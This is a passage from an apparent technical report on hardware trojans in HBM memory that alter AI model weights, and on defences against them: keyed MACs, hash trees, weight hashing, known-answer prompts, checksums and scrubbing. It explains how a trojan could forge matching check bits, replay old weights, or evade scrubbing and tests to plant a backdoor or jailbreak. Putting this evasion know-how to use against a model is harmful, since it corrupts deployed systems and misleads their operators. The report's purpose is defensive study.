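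The size of the encoder is unlikely to be an obstacle for a trojan that computes its own check bits. The encoder for Cerberus, which produces 32 check bits, is equivalent to 3,240 simple gates and occupies 0.0016 square millimetres in a 28-nanometre process. HBM3 divides its interface into 32 independent parts, and giving each part an encoder of this size would take up about 0.04 per cent of the stack's 121 square millimetres.

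These figures are for legitimate circuits made in an ordinary logic process, and circuits made in a DRAM process would be slower. A trojan designer at the memory company could plan the timing around the extra gates, while someone who altered a finished layout at the foundry would have to fit them into whatever timing slack remained. The weight-replacing trojan built by Warnecke and colleagues added no clock cycles, but it worked inside an accelerator on a programmable chip and didn't alter any check bits. A trojan in HBM could plausibly meet the timing, but this hasn't been tested.

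### Addresses and scrambling

Some codes cover the address as well as the data, so a correct word fetched from the wrong place fails the check. In an example from Wu and colleagues' protected on-chip memory, the data 124 at address BE has the check bits 6 (all in hexadecimal). If the memory returns the same data and check bits for address BF, the checker computes 2 instead of 6 and reports an attack. Such a code would expose the trojan by Nagarajan and colleagues that copies whole rows, even if the trojan copied the check bits too.

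Covering the address with the check bits wouldn't expose a change made in place. If the address *a* contributes a term *Qa* to the check bits, that term is the same before and after the change, so it cancels just as the other fifteen weights did. Covering the address stops a trojan from substituting a valid word that it has seen elsewhere, an attack that requires no knowledge of the code, but it doesn't stop a trojan from adding a codeword to the word already there.

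Many controllers also scramble data before storing it. They add a pseudo-random string of bits on a write and add the same string again on a read, which cancels it. Kamadan and colleagues explain that controllers do this to break up long runs of ones or zeros, which cause surges on the memory bus.

Scrambling hinders a trojan much less than it hinders Rowhammer. Cojocar and colleagues say that it makes it harder for an attacker to flip the right bits, which is true of Rowhammer because whether a cell flips depends on what it and its neighbours hold. But if the memory stores *c* + *s*, where *s* is the scrambling string, and a trojan adds the codeword *v*, the controller removes *s* and obtains *c* + *v*, with the flips in the same positions where the trojan made them.

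Scrambling does hinder a trojan designed to read a weight or replace it with a particular value, because both require the scrambling string. On the Intel servers that Kamadan and colleagues examined, the string appeared to be the same after every restart and on different machines, and their published files include it. A secret string that changed at each restart would hinder such a trojan more, but a trojan could still reverse a weight's sign without unscrambling it.

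### Encryption without authentication

Encryption hides the weights from a trojan in the memory, which doesn't have the secret key. Whether this prevents forgery depends on the cipher. One kind adds a secret stream of bits to the data, and a trojan's bit flips survive decryption unchanged, just as they survive descrambling.

Another kind encrypts a block of data as a unit. AES, the usual choice, encrypts 16 bytes at a time, or eight weights. A single flipped bit in the encrypted block makes all eight decrypt to unpredictable values. Whether the memory code detects the change depends on whether the controller computes the check bits before or after encryption. The table shows what happens when a trojan adds a codeword to the stored word.

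| Cipher | Check bits computed from encrypted data | Check bits computed from the original weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a secret stream | passes; the chosen bits flip | passes; the chosen bits flip |
| Encrypts 16 bytes as a unit | passes; up to eight weights per block become random | usually fails |

In the left-hand case with a block cipher, the memory reports no error but the processor receives scrambled data. This would probably be noticeable, because random bits read as bfloat16 numbers are often enormous. About nine times in ten, at least one of the eight numbers in a block would exceed 10<sup>20</sup> in magnitude. An attacker could wreck the model's output this way but could hardly plant a backdoor. Ruling out forgery altogether requires authentication, in which the check depends on a secret key.

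### Two codes at once

HBM's on-die and controller codes together form one longer code, so they are not two separate obstacles to a trojan. The controller turns 256 data bits into 272, and the die turns those into 304. Both steps are linear, so the combined code is too. A random change to the stored word would satisfy both codes about once in 2<sup>48</sup> (280 trillion) attempts, but a change built by running the desired flips through both encoders satisfies them every time.

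A trojan that acts after the on-die decoder has to satisfy only the controller's code, plus parity if it acts on the link itself. Adding layers of checking therefore does little to stop a trojan that supplies matching check bits, although it helps a great deal in catching trojans that don't.

The second layer is still useful because the memory's maker designs the on-die code and the processor's maker designs the controller's, so a trojan in the cells needs information from both companies. The protection this gives depends on how well the processor's maker keeps its code secret and how hard that code is to recover.

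### Evidence from working attacks

Rowhammer provides the best evidence that real controllers accept carefully chosen flips. Cojocar and colleagues first recovered the error-correcting code, then controlled which cells flipped through the data stored in memory, which let them assemble combinations of flips that bypassed the code. Kamadan and colleagues produced visible flips on Intel servers within about two and a half hours without crashing them. According to their analysis, two flips can be enough to cause a false repair because the decoder tries to repair errors affecting a whole chip.

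Both were software attacks on unmodified memory chips. They show that a known error-correcting code can be defeated, but not whether a circuit hidden in a memory die could do this on demand.

The published trojans don't settle whether a trojan can supply matching check bits. The DRAM designs by Nagarajan and colleagues leak data or cause faults by tampering with refresh, neither of which requires forging check bits. The papers on the controller trojan by Zhao, Hu and colleagues don't discuss error correction, and trojans inside accelerators don't need to forge check bits.

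The lack of an example is only weak evidence that the attack is difficult. Researchers who build memory trojans have mostly left error correction out of their tests, so they have had little reason to try it. A convincing demonstration would put a trojan in the data path of a simulated or programmable HBM base die, run it at realistic speed against a controller's working error-correcting code, and show a changed weight arriving with a zero syndrome. The mathematics leaves little doubt that the syndrome would be zero. It is less certain that an attacker could obtain the controller's code and fit the circuit into a real memory stack unnoticed.

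## Keyed checks and hashes of the weights

An error-correcting code lets a controller repair accidental damage, but anyone who has worked out the code can compute matching check bits for any data. To show that data came from someone who holds a secret key, memory systems usually use a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that only a holder of the key can compute. Without the key, a trojan in an HBM stack can't produce the tag for a false weight, even if its designer has complete plans of the circuit that makes the tags.

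A failed MAC check doesn't show which bit is wrong, so systems that use MACs normally also keep an error-correcting code to fix errors caused by worn cells and stray particles.

### What the tag covers

Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020), in *MgX*, a memory-protection scheme for accelerators, compute the tag for a block of memory as

MAC = *H<sub>k</sub>*(*V*, *PA* || *VN*).

*H* is a hash function that uses the secret key *k*, and *V* is the block's encrypted data. *PA* is the block's address, *VN* is a version number that increases with each write to that address, and || joins the two numbers. The accelerator computes the tag when it writes the block and again when it reads the block back.

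Including the data in the calculation of a keyed tag exposes any change made in place. A guess at a 64-bit tag succeeds about once in 1.8 × 10¹⁹ attempts. Flipping a fixed pattern of bits works no better, because the matching change to the tag depends on the key. Including the address exposes a valid block that a trojan has copied, with its tag, to another location. Including a version number exposes old data, but only if the accelerator has a reliable record of the current number.

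### Old values and hash trees

If an operator finds a flaw in a model and loads a corrected version at the same addresses, a trojan that has kept some of the old blocks can return them later with their old tags and version numbers. The trojan needs no key for this replay attack, because the accelerator computed those tags for that data at those addresses.

The accelerator would detect the old version numbers if it kept the current ones on its own chip. General-purpose processors can't do this, because programs write to memory in any order and each small block needs its own version number. Hua and colleagues give the example of Intel's SGX, which protects selected programs and their data. It uses a 56-bit version number for every 64 bytes, which adds 11 per cent to storage and memory traffic. Most of these numbers have to be stored in the same untrusted memory as the data, where a trojan can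 replay them too.

A hash tree, or Merkle tree, solves this problem. The processor hashes the version numbers or tags in small groups, then hashes groups of those hashes, and so on until only one, the root, remains. The root stays on the processor, where the trojan can't change it. To check a block, the processor recomputes the hashes on the path from that block to the root. A replayed block fails the check because the root reflects the latest write.

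Checking takes time. A tree with eight branches at each node would need eleven levels to cover 140 GB in 64-byte blocks, or nine levels with 4,096-byte blocks. Processors cache recently verified values so they don't have to follow the whole path at every read.

Another solution is to store the check values where the suspect memory can't alter them. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2020), a design for packages that contain untrusted chips, puts them in a separate, trusted memory. A trojan can then replay the data but not the check value. The paper's example is a Hamming code with four check bits per byte, which needs 50 per cent more memory and is still weak against a designer who chooses which bits to flip. In the standard arrangement of that code, flipping the first three data bits leaves all four check bits unchanged. A cryptographic hash in the same trusted memory would be much harder to match.

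*SecDDR* (2022) protects the connection between processor and memory module from an attacker who taps it. It encrypts the MAC differently for each transfer, so replaying a recorded transfer fails. The module stores the MAC, but only the processor verifies it. A trojan inside the memory chips could apparently still return an old block with its old MAC, and the module would encrypt that MAC for the new transfer as if it were current.

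### The cost when weights stay fixed

Replay is much easier to prevent during inference because the accelerator only reads the weights. Hua and colleagues therefore keep one version number for the whole model in a register on the chip, so the weights need no version numbers in memory and no hash tree. The number increases when the user loads a new model, which makes every tag from the previous model fail.

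The tags still take up space, and the amount depends on how much data each one covers. The table shows the space needed for a 140 GB model with 8-byte tags. The last row assumes a model with 80 layers.

| Data under each tag | Number of tags | Storage for tags | Extra traffic when reading all weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 2.2 billion | 17.5 GB | 12.5% |
| 512 bytes | 273 million | 2.2 GB | 1.6% |
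| 4 KiB | 34 million | 0.27 GB | 0.2% |
| one layer | 80 | 640 bytes | none, if the tags stay on the chip |

Large blocks suit accelerators, which fetch weights in long runs. But an accelerator has to read a whole block before it can check any part of it, so it must either wait for the rest of the block or begin computing with weights that may fail the check.

### Accelerators that authenticate their memory

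Hua and colleagues simulated their scheme on CHaiDNN, an open-source accelerator from Xilinx, and report a slowdown of less than 1 per cent, compared with 20 to 30 per cent for conventional protection with a hash tree.

*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), by the same team, describes a fuller system based on this idea. Its accelerator accepts encrypted weights from a remote user, stores them in protected memory and signs a hash of them along with each result. The user can check the signature to verify that the accelerator started with the right model. In simulation, authentication and encryption together added 2.4 per cent to memory traffic during inference, compared with 35.3 per cent for a conventional scheme.

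The slowdown is less clear. The text gives an average of 1.05 per cent, but a comparison table gives a factor of 1.05 for one network, which is a 5 per cent slowdown. The other averages in the text also look like factors printed as percentages, so 5 per cent is the safer reading. A working FPGA prototype had a slowdown of about 3 per cent, but it only encrypted its memory, so that figure does not include any slowdown from authentication.

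*SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of tags to one per layer, which is small enough to keep on the chip. The accelerator computes a MAC for each block as it reads a layer, then combines the MACs with exclusive-or. The order of the blocks doesn't affect the result, so a simple version would accept a layer whose blocks an attacker had rearranged. SeDA prevents this by including each block's address and its position in the network when it computes the block's MAC.

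The table gives the slowdowns from their simulation of a server accelerator. "MGX" is their implementation of the scheme by Hua and colleagues.

| Scheme | 64-byte blocks | 512-byte blocks |
|---|---|---|
| SGX-style, with hash tree | 22.04% | 8.49% |
| MGX, without hash tree | 10.93% | 4.28% |
| SeDA, one tag per layer | under 1% | under 1% |

These figures for MGX are well above the 1 per cent its designers report. Part of the difference probably comes from block size. Hua and colleagues match each block to the amount of data the accelerator moves at once, whereas Xuan and colleagues fixed it at 64 or 512 bytes. A fixed block can overlap two of the pieces the accelerator moves, so the accelerator reads and checks some data twice.

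*Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), a successor to SeDA, adds a method for choosing block sizes that fit how each layer divides its data. It reports the same extra traffic as SeDA (0.12 per cent for the server accelerator and 0.03 per cent for a mobile one) and less than 1.6 per cent more energy for memory access.

Both designs can also use a single tag for all the weights. The check then finishes only when inference ends, so a system that relied on it would have to hold back each answer until the check passed. A language model would need a complete check for every token. A model that reads only some of its weights for each token, such as a mixture-of-experts model, would need a tag for each separately loaded group, because checking a single tag would require reading all the weights.

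Nobody has shown these low overheads on a data-centre GPU. The simulated server accelerator is modelled on Google's first TPU, with 20 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth, about a hundredth of what one HBM4 stack delivers. Hua and colleagues estimate that 344 small encryption engines would keep up with the first TPU's memory and add 0.3 per cent to its area. At the speed they quote for each engine, one HBM4 stack would need about 16,500 engines, which would cover 51 square millimetres and draw 64 watts in the same 28-nanometre process. A modern process and faster engines would make both figures much smaller, and SeDA's encryption method needs fewer engines. Still, how much area and power the cryptographic circuits would need at HBM speeds remains an open question, separate from the overhead of fetching tags.

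All four papers assume that the accelerator is sound and the memory is untrusted, so their designs suit a buyer who doubts the memory supplier. The designs check weights at every use, so they would catch a trojan in the memory even if it falsified only one read in a billion. These designs would not stop the trojan by Warnecke and colleagues, which replaces weights on their way into the accelerator's buffer. By then the weights have already passed the MAC check. GuardNN's signature would also still be valid, because it covers the weights that the user loaded, not the values that reached the arithmetic units.

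### MACs in the space for check bits

Server processors can store a MAC without extra memory by putting it where the error-correcting code's check bits normally go. *A Write-Friendly and Fast-Recovery Scheme for Security Metadata in NVM* (2019) describes an earlier design, Synergy, which stores the MAC in the ninth chip of a memory module so that the processor can fetch it and the data in one access.

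*SafeGuard* (Fakhrzadehgan, Patt and colleagues, 2022) also keeps some error correction. A conventional module has 64 check bits for each 64-byte line, divided among eight words that each have their own SEC-DED code. SafeGuard treats the line as one unit. It uses 10 bits to correct a single error anywhere in the line, 8 for a type of fault that affects a column of bits, and the remaining 46 for a MAC. A random change passes a 46-bit MAC about once in 70 trillion attempts. The simulated slowdown was 0.7 per cent.

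A version for modules that must survive the loss of a whole chip has room for only a 32-bit MAC. *CSI:Rowhammer* also replaces the usual error-correcting code with a MAC, and leaves correction to a software routine that runs when a check fails. Its simulated latency overhead is below 0.75 per cent when there are no errors.

Both projects were designed to stop Rowhammer. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues assume a remote attacker who can flip bits but has no physical access to the machine. A trojan in the memory chips could do more, because it could save a line with its MAC and return both later. But if the weights stay fixed under one key, there would be no older version to return.

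Intel sells processors with a similar feature, an optional mode that computes a MAC for each cache line and stores it in the memory set aside for error correction (Intel, 2026). The document gives the MAC's length as 28 bits in some places and 29 in others. Even with 28 bits, a forged line would pass only once in 268 million attempts, and after each failure the processor would mark the data as poisoned and return a fixed pattern instead. Intel acknowledges that the mode leaves less space for the error-correcting code and therefore lowers reliability.

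HBM has room for the same approach. The controller has 16 check bits for every 32-byte word, and a SEC-DED code for that much data needs only 10. Across a 512-byte block, the six spare bits per word add up to 96, enough for a 64-bit MAC with no extra storage or traffic. The controller would still correct single flips, and the MAC would expose the changes that SEC-DED misses or miscorrects. The accelerator would have to read all sixteen words in a block before it could verify any of them, a small burden when loading a matrix of several megabytes.

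### Randomised codes

A MAC needs a key, which the processor must generate and protect. An algebraic manipulation detection code instead uses a new random number, which the encoder picks at each write, to compute the check value. The trojan's designer therefore can't work out in advance which change to the check value will match a given change to the data.

In the simplest case, the data is one number *s*. The encoder picks a random *x* and stores *s*, *x* and the check value

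*f* = *x*³ + *sx*.

Adding 1 to *s* changes the correct check value by *x*. A trojan that adds 1 to *s* and a fixed amount to *f* succeeds only if that amount happens to equal *x*. With arithmetic in a finite set of *q* numbers, this happens once in *q* writes. The cubic term guards against trojans that also change *x*.

For data made of *d* numbers, *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s<sub>d</sub>*, the check value is

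*f* = *x*<sup>*d*+2</sup> + *s*<sub>1</sub>*x* + *s*<sub>2</sub>*x*² + … + *s<sub>d</sub>x<sup>d</sup>*.

If a designer fixes a change to the data in advance, the change passes only if *x* is a root of a certain polynomial of degree at most *d* + 1. At most *d* + 1 of the *q* possible values of *x* therefore let it through. In binary arithmetic, this argument holds only if *d* is odd. A 32-byte HBM read contains eight 32-bit numbers, so adding a zero makes *d* = 9. The chance that the change passes is then at most 10 in 2³², or about one in 430 million.

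This guarantee applies only if the trojan's change doesn't depend on *x*. Because *x* is stored beside the data, a trojan can read it as it passes and compute the right check value for any false weight. The code defeats the simplest trojan, a handful of gates that always flip the same wires, but a designer can evade it by adding multipliers that work within the memory's timing limits. To stop that larger trojan as well, the processor would have to hide *x*, which requires a secret.

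Random numbers don't prevent replay either, because an old block returns with its own *x* and its own check value.

### Encryption without integrity or freshness

Confidential computing hardware protects a customer's data from the owner of the machine that processes it. It usually encrypts memory, but encrypted memory doesn't always have a MAC, and a MAC doesn't always protect against replay.

Two attacks from 2025, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, exploited these gaps with a memory interposer. Here, an interposer is a small circuit that an attacker inserts between a server's processor and its memory module, not the slab of wiring inside an HBM package. The circuit can record and alter everything that passes between the processor and the memory.

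Intel's technical paper shows why such a device can be useful against encrypted memory. The cipher combines the data with a key and the address, neither of which changes between writes, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result. An attacker can therefore recognise repeated values, and can also put an old encrypted value back, which the processor will decrypt correctly. Adding Intel's MAC stops the attacker from inventing new values, but an old line with its old MAC should still pass because the MAC's listed inputs don't include a version number. They are the encrypted data, a value derived from the address, some ownership and error flags, and the key.

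A trojan in a memory chip has an advantage over an interposer because nobody has to enter the data centre to install it. But it can do less to the weights, because the memory key changes when the machine restarts and the trojan can replay only what the processor has written since then. If the operator loads one model and never changes it, the trojan can replay only the weights themselves and whatever was stored at their addresses earlier in the session.

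Lee and colleagues find that some security models assume HBM is trustworthy. A GPU designed on that assumption has no reason to encrypt weights in HBM or attach MACs to them, so the ordinary error-correcting codes would be the only check on a trojan in the stack. Buyers of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs should therefore ask whether confidential-computing mode authenticates HBM, because encryption between the host and the GPU would not protect weights after they arrive.

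### Hashing the loaded weights

Operators can also check weights in software, without waiting for new memory controllers. The simplest method is to hash the weights and compare the result with a hash of the master copy.

The host computer usually hashes the weights before it sends the model to the GPU. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) notes that hashing a 100 GB model on a CPU can take several minutes, and that the weights can change between the check and their use. The paper, from Intel Labs, proposes hashing the weights on the GPU, using the copy that the model will run on. Its framework arranges the hashes in a tree, so an operator can recheck one layer without rehashing the others.

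They aim for less than a millisecond per gigabyte. That is ambitious, because just reading a gigabyte takes a millisecond at 1 terabyte a second, the speed they give as typical for GPUs. If a GPU could hash a gigabyte in a millisecond, a 140 GB model would take about 0.14 seconds. A language model that uses all its weights reads them once for each step of output, so hashing them all once every thousand steps would increase weight reads by only 0.1 per cent.

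Hashing the weights on the GPU would expose tampering with the stored values, including changes that on-die correction or a SEC-DED controller missed. It would also expose tampering that alters the weights on every read, because the hashing program would receive the same altered weights as the model.

A trojan could escape hashing if its trigger is a feature of the user's input, because hashing would never set it off. If it instead falsifies one in a thousand reads of a certain block, at random, each hash has a one in a thousand chance of exposing it, and an operator would need about 3,000 hashes for a 95 per cent chance. A MAC in the memory controller would expose this second trojan at its first false read.

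A trojan placed after the memory's own checks could also escape detection if it affects only the path the model uses. Hashing and matrix multiplication run different programs, so a trojan in the circuits that load weights for multiplication could leave the hash unchanged. A suspect GPU poses a further problem because it both computes and reports the hash. Spoczynski and Melara list hardware attestation, in which the hardware provides cryptographic evidence for the result, as a future capability that depends on new Intel technology. Attestation would help against a dishonest host but not against a trojan in the attestation circuits.

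### Prompts with known answers

An operator can run a fixed set of prompts on a trusted machine, record the results, and later compare them with the results of the same prompts on the machine under test. This tests the entire route the weights take through the hardware, including the arithmetic units, so it is one of the few ways to expose a trojan that acts after the weights have passed every hardware check.

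The comparison should use the model's numerical scores as well as its final answers. A backdoor like the best one by Rakin and colleagues would cause only about two more mistakes per thousand test images, too few to notice. But altered weights can shift the scores on many images without changing the answers. Processors that add numbers in a different order get slightly different results because of rounding, so the operator has to allow for small differences, and a trojan whose effect stays within that allowance would pass.

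The main weakness of these tests is that they can miss a trojan that acts only when triggered. An operator would need about 15,000 ordinary photographs for a 95 per cent chance of setting off the simpler controller trojan by Zhao and colleagues, which checks for one pattern. A test set of any practical size would almost certainly miss the version that checks for two patterns. Tests would also miss a trojan that waits for a certain date or number of inputs, unless they ran after it had begun to act. Tests scattered through normal service are therefore more useful than a single test on delivery.

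### Checksums through matrix multiplication

A matrix checksum tests the model's real computations while they run. Most of a neural network's work is multiplying a weight matrix *W* by an input vector *x* to get an output vector *y* = *Wx*. Before deployment, a trusted machine sums each column of *W* and stores the results as a row vector *c*. The entries of *y* must then add up to *cx*.

For example, let the rows of *W* be (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *x* be (5, 6). The outputs are 17 and 39, which add up to 56. The column sums are 4 and 6, and 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 is also 56. If a trojan changes the 4 in the matrix to 7, the second output becomes 57 and the total rises to 74, so the check fails.

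A trojan designer can evade this version of the checksum. If the trojan also changes the 2 to −1, the column sum stays the same, the outputs are −1 and 57, and their total is still 56. The checksum is a linear code without a key and has the same weakness as the codes in memory.

To fix this, the trusted machine chooses a secret random multiplier for each row and multiplies the row by it before computing the column sums. With multipliers 2 and 5, the new sums are 17 and 24, and the expected total is 17 × 5 + 24 × 6 = 229. The correct outputs give 2 × 17 + 5 × 39 = 229, but the tampered outputs give 2 × (−1) + 5 × 57 = 283. In exact arithmetic, if each multiplier is equally likely to take any of 65,536 values, any error in the outputs escapes detection with a probability of at most 1 in 65,536.

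The check adds 16,384 multiplications to the 67 million needed to multiply an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix by one vector, an increase of 0.02 per cent. The column sums need protection because a trojan that could read both the matrix and its sums could solve for the multipliers. For a 140 GB model made of matrices this size, the sums would occupy about 17 MB at two bytes each, so an accelerator might keep them on its own chip or store them in memory, protected by encryption and a MAC.

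The check runs with every multiplication, so it can expose a trojan that alters even a single read. It also covers weights that change in the buffer and errors in the arithmetic units, which a memory MAC would miss. One trojan by Ahmed and colleagues swaps two output scores. Plain column sums would miss the swap because the total stays the same, but secret multipliers would expose it if it happened before the check.

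Neural networks use low-precision numbers, so rounding means the two totals never agree perfectly, and the operator must set a tolerance. Flipping the top exponent bit of a weight would usually push the difference past any reasonable tolerance, but a backdoor made of many small changes might not. A trojan would also escape detection if it altered the outputs after the comparison or forced the comparison to succeed. Column sums can't check the steps between matrix multiplications, such as the functions that turn scores into probabilities, because those steps are not linear.

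## Memory scrubbing

Ordinary error correction tests a word only when the processor reads it, so a wrong bit in data that is not being read can go unnoticed for days. Scrubbing checks that data too. *Scrub Control* (Jose, 2025), a page of the Linux kernel's documentation, describes scrubbing as a process in which an error-correction engine reads each memory location, corrects the data if needed and writes it back. It can run in the background while the memory is idle, which engineers call patrol scrubbing, or on demand over a chosen range of addresses.

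The main purpose of scrubbing is to stop accidental errors from building up. SEC-DED can repair one wrong bit in a word, but if a second bit fails before anything rewrites the first, the word becomes uncorrectable. Scrubbing also finds uncorrectable errors in memory that no program is using, so the operating system can keep that memory out of use.

### Two scrubbers and two sets of check bits

A scrubber in the memory controller uses the controller's check bits and reads data over the same connection as any other read. A scrubber inside the DRAM uses the on-die check bits and never sends the data out of the die, which saves time and energy.

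The memory controller's scrubbing and the chip's own scrubbing do not duplicate each other. A DDR5 chip silently corrects single-bit errors on ordinary reads, so a scrubbing controller receives the right data and has no reason to rewrite the faulty cell. *Self-Managing DRAM* (2022), a proposal for letting memory chips maintain themselves, recommends using both scrubbers on servers because the controller's code is usually stronger and the chip's own scrubbing has less overhead.

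### One pass through a DDR5 chip

The DDR5 standard calls the chip's own scrubbing error check and scrub (ECS). According to Micron's *DDR5 SDRAM Product Core Data Sheet* (2021), the chip does the following for each word:

1. It opens a row and reads 128 data bits with their 8 check bits.
2. It decodes the word to see whether data and check bits match.
3. It corrects a single wrong bit, whether in the data or in the check bits.
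4. It writes the word back to the cells.
5. It updates its error counts and moves on to the next word.

The chip works along a row, then through the rows of a bank, then through the other banks. A 16-gigabit chip has 2<sup>27</sup> words, about 134 million. Micron gives 24 hours as the recommended time for a full pass, which requires one word every

86,400 s / 2<sup>27</sup> = 0.644 ms

on average. Each word takes at least 110 nanoseconds, so scrubbing occupies less than 0.02 per cent of the chip's time.

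By default, the chip schedules scrubbing itself. In manual mode, the controller sends a command for each word and sets the pace. A manual pass with no pauses would take about 15 seconds, but the chip could do nothing else during that time. An operator who suspected tampering could in principle check a whole chip within minutes, if the server's firmware offered that option.

### Thresholds and result registers

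The chip reports its findings through mode registers, small stores for settings and status that the controller can read.

| Register | Contents |
|---|---|
| MR14 | automatic or manual mode; whether to count rows or words with errors; counter reset |
| MR15 | reporting threshold; whether to write corrected words back |
| MR16 to MR18 | address of the row with the most faulty words |
| MR19 | approximate number of faulty words in that row |
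| MR20 | approximate number of rows, or words, with errors in the whole die |

The registers omit small counts. By default, MR20 counts rows with at least one error, and its threshold is 256 per gigabit, or 4,096 for a 16-gigabit chip. Above the threshold, it gives only a range, such as 4,096 to 8,191 or 8,192 to 16,383. The jailbreak in *PrisonBreak* needed at most 25 flips. If a trojan made 25 such flips in 25 different rows, the scrubber would repair them all, and MR20 would almost certainly read the same as it would have without them.

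MR16 to MR19 are more sensitive but report only one row, and only if it has at least four faulty words. A trojan that concentrated its changes in one row might therefore reveal that row's address, if no worn row had more errors.

The results also arrive late. The chip updates the registers at the end of each pass, so if a word is changed just after the scrubber has checked it, the change could take almost two days to appear in the count.

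Micron's chips can count errors without writing the corrected data back. This setting would suit an investigator, because altered bits would stay in place and the next pass would find them again. It would also leave accidental errors in place, which defeats the main purpose of scrubbing.

### Scrubbing in HBM

HBM stacks could scrub themselves before HBM3. *A 16-GB 640-GB/s HBM2E DRAM With a Data-Bus Window Extension Technique* describes an on-die error-correcting code with a self-scrubbing function and reports that together they reduced the rate of uncorrectable bit errors by a factor of 100,000.

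Murdock explains that an HBM3 device scrubs during either self-refresh or an all-bank refresh. In self-refresh, the memory maintains its own cells and serves no reads. In an all-bank refresh, the host commands the memory to restore the charge in the cells of every bank. An accelerator that serves a model around the clock will rarely put its memory into self-refresh, so scrubbing there depends mostly on all-bank refreshes.

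Controllers may avoid the all-bank refresh command because it makes every bank unavailable at once. *Micron® DDR5 SDRAM*, a 2019 white paper by Rooney and Koyle, describes a DDR5 alternative that refreshes one bank in each group while the others keep working. In simulations it raised throughput by 6 to 9 per cent. The conflict with scrubbing is mild in DDR5, where a 16-gigabit chip needs only one all-bank refresh every 0.644 milliseconds to finish scrubbing in a day. That schedule may not apply to HBM3.

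An HBM3 scrubber works on the full 304-bit word, so it also repairs the controller's check bits. The host can read the results from registers in the stack, but only through the IEEE 1500 test access port, a standard test interface separate from the data wires. A program on the accelerator can't reach these registers with an ordinary memory read, so the accelerator's hardware or firmware has to query the port and pass the results on. The severity signals are easier to get because they reach the controller with every read, but they cover only data that the accelerator requests.

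### Scrubbing on data-centre GPUs

GPU makers publish little about scrubbing. NVIDIA's overview of memory-error features for its Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs lists several, including error containment, page offlining, row remapping and correction of single-bit errors. It doesn't list scrubbing, but the GPUs may still have it, because the HBM3 stacks can scrub themselves.

According to a driver patch for AMD's MI300, quoted in Phoronix's *Linux 6.9 Adding AMD MI300 Row Retirement Support For Problematic HBM Memory*, HBM has a relatively high error rate and, unlike a memory module, can't be replaced individually. The hardware reports each uncorrectable error to Linux, and the driver can retire the affected row. An operator can therefore see uncorrectable errors on that GPU, but they don't show how many bits a scrubber has repaired.

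Programmable chips are again better documented. AMD's *HBM Reliability Options Tab* (2025) describes an optional controller scrubber that periodically corrects and rewrites single-bit errors in a selected range of HBM addresses. Intel's *Mailbox Command Definitions* lists one status bit for a correctable error found during a scrubbing read and another for the end of a scrub, so the host can learn that a scrub found an error.

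Server operators have more control over main memory. Linux offers a common interface for several kinds of scrubber, and depending on the hardware, an administrator can change the rate, scrub a particular range, or turn scrubbing off to improve performance. None of the hardware interfaces that Jose lists is specific to the HBM inside a GPU. A buyer who wants scrubbing results from a GPU should therefore ask the vendor whether the controller scrubs, how long a full pass takes, and whether the firmware reads the HBM stacks' own registers.

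### Four kinds of tampering

The table assumes that both scrubbers work as designed and that the controller uses a code that can correct errors.

| Change to the weights | Scrubber in the DRAM | Scrubber in the controller |
|---|---|---|
| One altered bit in the cells, old check bits | repairs it and may report it | finds no error if the die corrects the bit on the way out; otherwise repairs and may log it |
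| Several altered bits in one word, old check bits | repairs, detects or miscorrects them, depending on the code | does the same with whatever the die leaves wrong |
| Altered data with matching check bits | finds no error | finds no error if its own check bits match too |
| Read-time tampering | finds no error | finds no error unless the trojan also alters scrubbing reads before the check |

In the first case, the DRAM's scrubber permanently undoes the tampering. The controller's scrubber is useful when the bit changes earlier, on the vias during a write, because then only the controller's check bits can expose the change.

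When several bits are altered, a scrubber may hide the error by writing a wrong correction back to memory. In the eight-bit example, flipping positions 5, 6 and 7 left the word 01110110. A decoder that doesn't write to memory miscorrects this word to 01100110 and logs a corrected error on every read. A scrubber logs the error once and writes 01100110 back to memory. Every later read finds no error because 01100110 is a valid codeword, although all three data bits are still wrong.

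When two bits in a word flip, DDR5's on-die error-correcting code can miscorrect the word by flipping a third. Rooney and Koyle say that Micron arranges the code so that the third flip lands in a different part of the data from the first two, which lets the controller still detect them. But a scrubbing pass writes the whole word back, which stores the third wrong bit in the cells along with on-die check bits that match the corrupted data. The die's scrubber then finds no error in that word. The controller's check bits still come from the original weights, so the controller can expose the change if its own code doesn't miscorrect it.

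HBM4's symbol code, as Kim and colleagues describe it, is better at restoring altered weights. A scrubber using it would restore a two-byte weight stored in one symbol, even if the trojan had changed every bit.

When the check bits match the altered data, the scrubber reads a valid word and does not change it. If a trojan in the cells makes the altered data match only the on-die code, the data will pass the die's scrubber but can still fail the controller's check.

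Read-time tampering leaves the stored word correct. The scrubber in the DRAM reads that word without sending it over the vias or the link, so it can't detect a trojan in either place. The controller's reads cross both, and the controller could detect a trojan that altered the data without supplying matching check bits. However, a trojan with a narrow trigger would probably stay dormant during a scrub, especially a patrol scrub, which runs when the memory is idle. A trojan placed after the controller's decoder doesn't affect the scrub.

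Scrubbing could make read-time tampering permanent. If a trojan flipped three bits on their way to a SEC-DED controller during a scrub, the controller could miscorrect the word and write the wrong version to memory with matching check bits. This would happen only if the trojan's designer intended it or was careless, but an operator can't assume that the stored copy stays intact.

### What a clean pass leaves out

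Both scrubbers compare data with check bits stored in the same memory. Neither has a copy of the original model, so they cannot detect a model altered before loading or a weight altered just before the controller encoded it. Finding these changes requires comparing the model's hash with one from a trusted copy.

A scrubber inside the DRAM has a further weakness, because it belongs to the device under suspicion. Its decoder, address counter, error counts and result registers are all in the memory, where a trojan could leave its own changes out of the count or make the scrubber skip certain words. *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* notes that the specifications of JEDEC, the industry's standards body, do not constrain the design of on-die codes, which are undisclosed. A buyer therefore has little basis for predicting what a trojan-free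 chip would report, which makes the reports hard to check from outside.

The controller's scrubber is more trustworthy in this respect, provided that a different company made the processor.

### Faster repair and rarely used weights

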